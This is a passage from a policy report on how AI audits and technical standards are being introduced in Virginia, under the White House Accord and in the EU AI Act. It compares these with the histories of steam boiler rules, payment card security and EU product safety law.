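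The version that became law in April 2026 only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a joint legislative commission to examine the risks of AI systems used in the state, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what standards are available, what other states do, and how much a verification scheme would cost. If the commission favours such a scheme, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026.

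The law therefore creates no duties or penalties for companies or auditors. Just before the deadline, the Transparency Coalition expected legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The study examines whether anyone can measure the risks that auditors are supposed to assess, a question the Illinois law leaves open.

### The White House Accord: auditors first, standards a month later

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, monitor risks, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms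 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding", so the accord carries no legal penalty for a company that breaks it.

The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the government's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

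The auditor has no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or specifies what the auditor may see. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, agree on a narrow scope and still be waiting for results a year later without missing a deadline.

The companies will also choose their auditors up to a month before they have standards for the auditors to apply. If an auditor helps write those standards, it may later have to judge its own work, which AB 1405 prohibits for the audits it covers. The early start could be useful if the auditor only points out where a draft is too vague to test. For example, it could point out that "we limit dangerous capabilities" can't be checked because the draft doesn't name the tests the company will run before every release.

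Audit firms have criticised the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose their business relationships, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules, which it argues would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

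The objection is sound despite the commercial interest behind it, and Desai's proposals would make a bad audit easier to recognise. But accreditation alone would not be enough, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. Strict accreditation rules could also exclude small non-profits such as METR, which know more about frontier models than most accounting firms. Desai herself writes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks, which supports using the joint teams that Brundage and colleagues propose.

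### Four different orders

The four approaches will overlap over the next two years.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Virginia's study |
| 31 December 2026 | External auditors hired by the six companies in the accord |
| 1 January 2027 | First disclosure statements in Illinois |
| 31 January 2027 | The six companies' minimum internal standards |
| 1 January 2028 | Start of the framework and audit duties in Illinois; California's criteria for verification organisations |
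| 1 January 2029 | California's registry and its ban on unregistered auditors; first yearly report by Illinois officials, with any recommended changes to the law |

Illinois imposed the audit requirement first and left auditors and companies to work out the details. Audit firms have about 18 months from the signing of the law to hire experts, after which they will have a guaranteed market. If auditors have not agreed on good practice by 2028, the first reports may be hard to compare.

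California began by setting rules for auditors, which could prevent some of the problems New York City had with unsuitable auditors and poorly explained results. But California doesn't require developers to hire the firms that pay to register there, so those firms' most reliable customers may be companies that need an audit under the Illinois law.

The two states' laws could therefore complement each other, because Illinois auditors could use California's criteria as evidence of what "best practices" means. But California's agency might not publish those criteria until the day the Illinois audits begin. If California finished six months early, developers could choose among officially designated organisations for their first audits.

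Virginia's order for a study carries the least risk of a badly designed rule, but it does not train auditors or give anyone access to a developer's records. The accord is the fastest of the four and the easiest to satisfy with a superficial audit, but it could provide useful experience before 2028 if the six companies published what their auditors examined, what the auditors could not see and how long the work took. Illinois officials could then give more precise guidance on what they expect.

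### What Congress might change

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

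None of the three would override stronger state laws, but Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law instead of the Illinois Act if state officials designate that law as a substitute. To qualify, the federal law must require independent third-party audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. These audits must also cover how the developer reports critical safety incidents, which the Illinois audit does not. Government evaluators inside a company might learn more than a hired auditor would, but Illinois officials would have to decide whether the evaluators' work counts as a third-party audit.

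## Why did the EU postpone its AI rules to wait for standards?

The EU's AI Act leaves the technical detail of its rules for high-risk systems to private standards bodies, which missed two deadlines to supply it. In July 2026 the EU postponed those rules, from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Governments were also late to appoint the authorities and assessors the rules require. Companies could have complied without the standards, but at greater cost and with less certainty. Some that hoped to assess their own systems would have had to hire an outside assessor.

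### What a company gains by following a standard

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI for robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. The maker of such a system (the "provider" in the Act) must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. The wording is broad. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy must reach an "appropriate" level. Merrow, the invented maker of hiring software, could not tell from this wording how many older applicants its data should include or how often its scores may be wrong.

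Since 1985, EU legislators have written the essential requirements of product law and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a formal request to one of three recognised standards bodies, and a committee of experts drafts the standard. Commission officials then check the standard against the law and the request. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

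From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission noted in its 2025 request for AI standards that the presumption extends only to those requirements. A standard on data would therefore help Merrow if a regulator questioned its training data, but not if the regulator questioned its human oversight.

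Even with the presumption, a regulator can still show that Merrow's software breaks the law, but the burden of proof is on the regulator. Without a standard, Merrow must choose its own method, explain why the result is "sufficiently representative", and accept the risk that a regulator will disagree two years later.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act need no third-party audit. Merrow would check its own quality management and technical documentation, sign a declaration that the software complies, and add the CE mark. Harmonised standards would make this easier, but Merrow may assess itself without them.

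The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A notified body may have to assess these systems, depending in some cases on whether standards exist.

| Type of high-risk system | Provider follows standards covering every requirement | Standards are missing or the provider follows only some |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and other listed uses except biometrics | Provider assesses itself | Provider assesses itself |
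| Biometrics | Provider may assess itself or use a notified body | Notified body |
| Products that always need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Notified body | Notified body |
| Products whose makers may assess themselves if they follow standards, such as some toys | Maker may assess itself | Notified body |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority does the notified body's job.

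The last row comes from Article 43 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) (the Digital Omnibus on AI). A toy maker that follows every toy standard can assess itself only if it also follows AI standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Finishing half of the AI standards would not help this company avoid an outside assessment.

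Manufacturers have already faced a lack of standards under EU rules on radio equipment. According to Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, no harmonised standards existed for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive assessments by notified bodies.

### What a notified body examines

A notified body examines more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit requires. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, it assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for the specific AI system. It can have full access to the provider's training and testing data, and it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only if it gives reasons and has tried all other reasonable means of checking compliance.

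A certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a regulated product. The notified body visits periodically to audit the provider's quality management. The provider needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system, but not for changes that it planned and documented in the original assessment. This exemption could work well for software that keeps learning within known limits, but it also gives a provider good reason to describe its planned changes as broadly as the notified body will accept.

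These powers are useful only if there are enough notified bodies. According to a March 2026 briefing from the European Parliament's research service, delays in designating them were one of the bottlenecks that led to the postponement. The briefing gives no count, so the size of the shortage is unclear. The Commission must publish a list of the bodies that national governments have designated, where readers can look for a current figure.

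The 2026 regulation is meant to increase the supply of assessors. An organisation that wants to assess both AI and, say, medical devices can submit one application and go through one assessment where the product law provides for this. Bodies that already assess products under other EU laws may also assess the AI in them, if authorities have already checked their independence and expertise. According to the regulation's preamble, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The duties for AI in products begin six months after that, so the temporary power will mostly help makers who want an early assessment. Those who wait until 2028 will depend on how quickly governments process the applications.

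### From the request to the postponement

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives most of the dates before the postponement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and sets a new deadline of August 2025 |
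| August 2025 | The standards bodies miss the new deadline |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards |
| 8 July 2026 | The Parliament and the Council sign the regulation, with fixed dates instead |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites the first harmonised standard for the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act |
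| 2 August 2028 | The rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

According to the Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on the postponement on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the date both institutions adopted it, which seems to be a mistake. They signed it on 8 July, according to the EU's legal database, and the EU published it on 24 July, nine days before the original rules for most high-risk systems would have started.

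Under the November 2025 proposal, the Commission would have announced when standards or other suitable tools were available. The rules would have applied to the listed uses six months after the announcement and to AI in products 12 months after it. If the Commission had made the announcement on 1 February 2027, Merrow's duties would have begun on 1 August 2027. Without an announcement, the rules would still have applied to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028.

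The final regulation kept only these last two dates. According to the Parliament's briefing, the technology industry association CCIA Europe had asked for fixed deadlines, while the small-business group SME United wanted the link to standards. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and nobody can delay the rules by slowing work on the standards. But a company could now face the full duties without any of the standards it was waiting for. Under the regulation's preamble, the Commission should make sure that supporting measures are ready "in due time", but the preamble provides no further delay if they are not.

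The preamble justifies the postponement by citing the risk of significantly higher costs for companies. According to the briefing, the Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical. That reason is hard to accept, because the change delays new protections for job applicants and borrowers by 16 months. The briefing reports no matching estimate of what they could lose from the delay.

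The new dates also let more systems qualify for the exemption for those already in use. If one unit is lawfully sold or put into use before the starting date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design does not change significantly. Merrow could therefore release a version in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years. A company that updates its software often will probably lose the exemption eventually, but it has a reason to describe each update as minor.

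### Why the standards were late

The original timetable was unrealistic. The Commission allowed 23 months from its first request, but a European standard takes about six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The first AI standard reached the Official Journal after 41 months, which was quick compared with that average.

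The committee also had to draft details for requirements that legislators could still change, because the Commission sent its request more than a year before the EU published the AI Act. The updated request came in June 2025, with a deadline only two months away. The committee had already missed a two-year deadline, so it was unlikely to meet this one.

CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, had set up a joint AI committee in 2021. The committee works by consensus, and Adam Leon Smith describes it as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. He says that the standards bodies had limited resources for such a broad task, and that the EU had asked for standards on some matters where there was no established good practice. A committee writing a standard for pressure-testing pipes can usually choose among methods that engineers already use, but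 it has much less to choose from when it must specify how a company should identify risks to fundamental rights.

Some of the disagreements are also about values. When the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the process, she observed that these standards involve discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights (Anjinho, 2025). Adding more engineers would not necessarily speed up agreement on questions such as how large a gap between women's and men's selection rates is acceptable.

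The committee also planned to write many standards. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, summarises a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, based on interviews with 23 European AI providers. It reports that CEN and CENELEC had about 35 standards in view, a number the Commission had criticised in a leaked assessment. The article also reports that applying one standard could take a company 6 to 12 months, and that a small or medium-sized company could spend at least €200,000 a year on compliance. An industry association has an interest in high cost estimates, but the complaint about the number of standards is more credible because the Commission made it too.

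The study also found that small companies had little representation on the committees, while large multinationals, often from outside Europe, dominated them. This is partly because a large company can pay an employee to attend years of meetings. Making the committees more representative could therefore slow them further, unless somebody pays for the smaller participants' time.

The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. These standards should eventually reduce duplicate testing, but they are supposed to build on AI standards that mostly do not exist yet.

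### What the fast track changed

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the AI standards sooner. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, describes two main changes. A smaller group would complete the most delayed drafts, and the standards would go through fewer stages before publication. Normally national standards bodies collect comments and vote on a draft during a public enquiry, before a separate formal vote. Under the exceptional measures, the enquiry can be the last step.

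The accelerated drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern is reasonable, because these subjects involve the most contested choices, and a small group can finish quickly by leaving out people who disagree. The public enquiry remains an important safeguard, but if it is the final stage, the drafters will be under pressure not to make major changes in response to comments.

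The fast track is behind schedule. The standards were due by the end of 2026, but the Parliament's timeline shows that all but one were still under development in October. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several may not arrive until April 2027.

Even publication in April 2027 would leave companies little time. CEN and CENELEC announced the publication of their first AI Act standard on 30 July 2026, and the Commission cited it 11 weeks later. If the April standards took as long to be cited, Merrow would have about five months after the citation before its duties began. That is less than the 6 to 12 months the German study allows for applying a single standard, so a careful company would start working from the drafts and accept that some details may change.

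### The first harmonised standard

The standard the Commission cited in October, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026) and applies to every sector. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. Merrow can use the standard to show that it has these procedures, but the standard doesn't set an accuracy level for the hiring software or a method for testing its treatment of women. Its requirements concern the organisation, as do those of ISO/IEC 42001, but following EN 18286 has a legal effect under the AI Act, while following ISO/IEC 42001 does not unless the Commission cites it.

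Finishing this standard early makes sense because quality management is a familiar subject, and companies can set up procedures before they know the exact tests those procedures must include. But EN 18286 does not change who has to assess any of the systems in the table above. A face recognition company that follows it fully still needs a notified body until there are standards for the system's data, accuracy and other requirements.

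### The Ombudsman's request for more openness

The people who write these standards help decide what the law means in practice, but the public knows little about them. In May 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

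This answer is strange because Commission officials take part in the committee's work. The Commission says it had seven observers registered with the committee. They attend meetings and advise on the law but cannot vote and do not write the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed all the drafts. The Commission could presumably have asked for the minutes of meetings that its staff were entitled to attend.

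Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It cited the EU Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction* to argue that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the principles of openness in lawmaking should apply to them. The Commission accepted that the judgment requires it to monitor the work in detail and check the final drafts. But it described standard-setting as a private activity and said it had no power to interfere in the technical content if the procedure was proper and the result complied with the law.

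On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. However, the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

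Her office announced the request two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request is not binding, and it reaches the private bodies only through the Commission. Still, the Commission has some leverage because it decides whom to ask for standards and whether to cite them. For example, it could make publishing the names of experts' employers a condition of its next request.

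Such openness would help people judge the standards. If the final standard on bias let each company choose its own fairness threshold, the presumption of conformity would protect a company with a very lenient one, a weakness similar to one already found in Europe's platform audits. Readers would want to know whether companies that sell hiring software had argued for that wording. After the Commission cites a standard, the Parliament or a member state can object that it doesn't satisfy the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. An objection is much easier to prepare if the minutes show what the committee considered and rejected.

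### Guidelines and common specifications

The Commission has two ways to help companies if the standards are still missing in December 2027. One is to issue non-binding guidelines on how to comply. CADE, citing documents seen by the news site Euractiv, reports that the Commission is preparing them. The guidelines could help Merrow by showing what evidence the Commission expects, but they would not give it a presumption of conformity. They also could not restore self-assessment for a face recognition company, because the Act allows such companies to assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications.

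Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself, and following them brings the same presumption of conformity as following harmonised standards. Article 41 of the AI Act allows them if, among other conditions, the standards bodies have failed to deliver on time and the Commission does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. A company may use another method if it can justify its solution as at least equivalent.

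The standards bodies have missed their deadline, so the Commission could argue that it may now write common specifications itself. It understandably prefers guidelines. To write specifications, it would have to settle the same disputes about data and bias that have delayed the committee, with far fewer experts, and take over work it has usually left to the standards bodies. But the option of writing them undermines the argument that the EU could only wait. The Commission could have adopted specifications for biometrics alone, where missing standards change who must assess the system, and left the committee to finish the rest.

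In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider changes to European standard-setting. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines, and clarify when it may use common specifications. Companies could also use interim results from standards work to support claims of conformity. This could help AI companies most, since even four years is twice as long as the first request for AI standards allowed.

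### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU began regulating general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, without waiting for standards. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. By October 2026, it had not yet requested harmonised standards for these models. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to standards.

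The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risks". A company that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own tests. The company can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

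This is one of the few places where EU policy calls for outside testing of frontier models. Excusing companies that search for a suitable evaluator and find none is sensible while so few evaluators exist, but companies could use the exception as an easy excuse because they decide who is suitable and what access to offer. The AI Office can ask for evidence of the search. The evaluation directly concerns the model's risks, unlike the yearly audit in Illinois, but a company can avoid the commitment by not signing.

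The European Parliament and Council state in the preamble to the 2026 regulation that signing the code does not bring a presumption of conformity. Developers may still rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the authorities have judged it adequate. The difference may be small in practice for a company on good terms with the AI Office. It would matter more in court, where the developer could use the code as evidence but could not insist that following it proves compliance.

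The EU therefore delayed its rules for CV-sorting software until standards were ready, but applied its rules for the most powerful models without standards. One practical reason is that fewer people must interpret the rules for those models. Relatively few companies develop general-purpose models, so the AI Office can discuss obligations with each of them. The high-risk rules cover far more companies, many of them small, and regulators in 27 countries could each interpret "sufficiently representative" differently.

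## Which came first in other industries, the standard or the law?

Other industries have used both orders. American engineers published a voluntary method for testing boilers more than 20 years before Massachusetts made boiler rules compulsory, but the detailed national code came after that law. Card companies wrote their own security standard, and a few states later put some or all of it into law. In Europe, product laws since 1985 have imposed the legal duty first, and some of the standards came years later. There is little evidence on which order prevents more harm, and the best figures come from American steamboats.

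### Steam boilers

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress responded with the first federal safety regulation, a weak inspection law, and passed a second steamboat law in 1852. The draft paper *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates how often boilers exploded relative to the distance people travelled on western rivers. The table gives simple averages of its yearly figures.

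| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 4.4 |
| 1834–1838 | 2.3 |
| 1839–1843 | 1.0 |
| 1848–1852 | 0.8 |
| 1853–1857 | 0.2 |

The rate fell by about 70% after the 1852 law, and Langlois and colleagues credit the law with a dramatic initial effect. They do not credit the 1838 law with one, although the rate more than halved after it too. Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s as boat owners adopted better equipment, such as the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boilers while the boat was docked. Without it, the water could run low, and the fire then weakened the exposed metal. These pumps spread widely just before 1852, so they may explain part of the improvement after that year.

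Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. Many people on the rivers probably learned of the findings only after 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

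Factory boilers remained dangerous for much longer. The insurer Hartford Steam Boiler recorded 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Hartford had its own inspectors and set high standards for construction. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), founded in 1880, published a voluntary code for testing boilers in 1884. Design World credits these efforts with some improvement, but more than 2,000 boilers exploded in ASME's first decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year. Many owners also raised the pressure to get more work out of their boilers, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, and much of the risk fell on their workers and neighbours.

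In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion and fire killed 58 people and injured 150, according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018). A manager at Hartford Steam Boiler blamed a defect "that was impossible to discover". His company inspected boilers, so he had an interest in that explanation. If he was right, better inspections alone would not have prevented the disaster, and the state also needed rules on how to build boilers.

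Massachusetts passed its boiler law in 1907 without waiting for a complete code. ASME had helped to overcome manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference", according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). The first rules filled only three pages. They included a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers and rules on the performance of plugs and rivets.

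ASME finished the 1914 edition of its national code and published it in 1915. Some boiler makers opposed the limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted separate inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. J.F. Ahern traces the national code to the Massachusetts law. Because of that law, manufacturers selling in Massachusetts could no longer hope to avoid rules altogether, though it set no deadline for a national code.

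States and cities then built the code into their own rules. In 1970 the US Department of Justice described a national association of boiler inspectors whose members were the chief inspectors of places that followed the ASME code. Massachusetts still relied on the code in a draft of its rules, *522 CMR* (2017), which defines an authorised boiler maker as one with ASME's permission to use its certification mark. Insurance company employees may inspect boilers there only with a state certificate of competency.

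Legal backing also gave the code's private authors more power. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) uses *ASME v. Hydrolevel*, a 1982 US Supreme Court case, to show how committee members can slant a standard or its interpretation to serve their own interests. The case concerned a rule that boilers must automatically cut off their fuel when the water falls too low.

The code's effect on factory explosions is hard to separate from that of better materials and more inspections. The evidence on railway locomotives is clearer. *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich, 2007) found that a federal inspection bureau sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, though at high cost, and that progress stalled after 1932. This supports giving inspectors legal powers, but it doesn't show whether the standard or the law should come first.

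### Payment card security

In 2004, card networks combined their separate security rules into one private standard, PCI DSS, without needing a legislature to act first, and they set their own deadlines. They had a reason to demand better security because the banks that issue cards often pay to replace them when thieves steal card numbers from a shop. They also had the power to demand it, since a shop must accept their terms to take card payments. The lawyer Graves explains that larger merchants must pass regular outside assessments and that everyone covered must have frequent scans for technical weaknesses. Companies that break the rules can face large fines after a breach.

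The standard did not prevent a theft of card data from the retailer TJX, which came to light in 2007 and allegedly exposed 45 million cards. InfoLawGroup's *Minnesota's "Plastic Card Security Act"* (2007) calculates that replacing all of them at $20 each would have cost $900 million. The contracts did not guarantee that banks could recover such costs from the retailer, and several states considered laws to give them that right.

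Minnesota passed the first of these laws in May 2007. It took one rule from the existing private standard, a ban on keeping certain card data after a sale, and made companies that broke it liable to banks for the costs of a breach. Banks could recover what they spent on replacing cards, refunding fraudulent charges, notifying customers and compensating cardholders (Minnesota Legislature, 2007).

Nevada went further and required businesses that accept cards to follow the whole standard from 1 January 2010, according to Hunton's *Nevada and New Hampshire Data Security and Privacy Laws Take Effect* (2010). A business that complied was liable for a breach only if it had been grossly negligent or had intentionally done wrong, according to Jones Day's *Nevada Imposes New Requirements for Credit Card Transactions and Data Transfers* (2009). A blog post, *Nevada is first state to incorporate* (2010),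 objected that the legislature had handed its power to private companies whose interests might differ from the law's aims. The drafting was also careless. Fox Rothschild's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard Comes to Nevada* (2009) notes that the law referred to compliance deadlines that were not in the standard, because the card companies had set them separately.

A Washington law of March 2010 protects a company from liability if an annual assessment confirmed its compliance within the year before the breach, according to Hunton's *Addition to Washington Breach Law Imposes Retailer Liability in Payment Card Breaches*. This rewards companies for getting assessed, but a shop that passed in January and installed insecure software in March could still be protected in November. A similar rule for AI would be riskier, since an AI developer may replace its model several times between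 yearly audits.

It is unclear how much the standard or the state laws reduced theft, because nobody can observe how many breaches would have happened without them. The case does show that a private standard can bind companies without a law when its backers control something the companies need.

### European product safety since 1985

Before 1985 the European Community tried to agree on laws that set detailed technical rules for products. In March of that year the British trade minister, Paul Channon, told Parliament that progress was "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985). Two months later, national governments agreed to put only the essential requirements into law and leave the details to standards bodies. They based this "new approach" on their experience with a 1973 law on low-voltage electrical equipment (Danish Environmental Protection Agency, *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards*).

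Governments pressed for the change mainly because different national rules obstructed trade, though they also wanted a high level of protection. They expected gaps in the standards. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) allowed the use of national standards "as a transitional measure" where European ones did not exist. Under the new approach, the European Commission had sent the standards bodies 90 requests covering 115 standards by 1988.

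Some standards came years after the laws they supported. The European Community adopted its machinery directive in 1989, but the standard for driverless industrial trucks did not appear in the Official Journal until March 1998, according to the commercial database Genorma. In the meantime, makers of these trucks had to meet the directive's general safety requirements and work out the details themselves. Workers had legal protection, but its strength depended on how well each maker and regulator understood a new kind of machine.

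New standards supporting a law can still appear more than a decade after the law passes. Four standards supporting the EU's 2011 law on construction products came out in April 2026, and three of them covered solid-fuel appliances (EVS's *Standards supporting the Construction Products Regulation* (2026)). Companies may already have had standards to follow before then, because new standards often replace older ones.

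Attempts to delay the law also have a precedent in machinery legislation, where the European Parliament complained in a report that the Council had gone further than the Commission "in an effort to delay the entry into force of the Directive". Legal deadlines gave standards bodies a reason to hurry but did not guarantee that every standard would be ready.

The new approach's effect on injuries is hard to determine. More than 40 years of use suggest that companies can operate under a law whose standards are incomplete, but do not prove that products became safer. A fair test would compare accidents involving similar products before and after each law, and separately before and after each standard.

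### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU is now taking the same approach to the security of digital products, from baby monitors to operating systems. Its Cyber Resilience Act has been in force since December 2024, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) sets fixed dates that do not depend on whether standards are ready.

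The European Commission asked for standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act in February 2025. The first came out 21 months later, on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are on the way, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first standard gives general principles for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning. Others will set detailed requirements for individual types of product.

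Seventeen of the standards supporting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act were already in the approval process in August, and their drafters expected to finish them by December 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). They cover products such as browsers, password managers and internet-connected toys. Several would require secure default settings, a list of the product's software components, and a way to deliver updates after sale. The standards are voluntary, although Poireault describes them as ones that vendors will have to meet. A manufacturer may use other technical means to show that its product satisfies the law (Sorena, *Harmonised standards and common specifications*).

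Late standards can still be expensive, for the same reason as under the AI Act. Makers of some "important" products, such as password managers, may assess their own products only if they follow cited standards, common specifications or an EU certification scheme. Otherwise, they would probably need a notified body. In July the Commission proposed giving the standards bodies two more months to meet their 2026 deadlines but did not propose changing the law's dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists more standards for 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the main duties begin.

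The EU staggered the start dates of duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited security flaws within 24 hours, which they can do without a finished standard on secure design. The Commission also published non-binding guidance with 67 practical examples (European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Until December 2027, people with insecure products bear most of the remaining risk.

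The first standard for the AI Act took 38 months from the Commission's request to publication, compared with 21 for the cybersecurity standards. The fixed date for the cybersecurity standards may have helped, but existing practice is probably a better explanation, because the AI Act also had a fixed date until the EU moved it. The cybersecurity standards could build on earlier ones for radio equipment and industrial control systems, while the AI committee had much less to borrow.

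### How far the comparison holds for AI

A few chosen cases cannot show whether standards or laws should come first in general. These cases are easy to find because their standards lasted. A standard that nobody adopted, or a law that kept a bad design in use, could support a different conclusion. In these cases, equipment, insurance and inspections also changed at the same time as the rules, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the other changes.

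AI also changes much faster than boilers did. The basic design of the western steamboat engine was settled by the end of the 1830s, and later improvements were mostly gradual. European standards take six years on average to develop, so a typical one finished today would have been started before ChatGPT existed. The Brussels Times reports that the EU's proposed reforms would let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent, which might help. But a limit on one type of model could still be obsolete by the time it is published. Requirements to keep records, report incidents or repeat tests after a major change should last longer, because they do not depend on how a model works.

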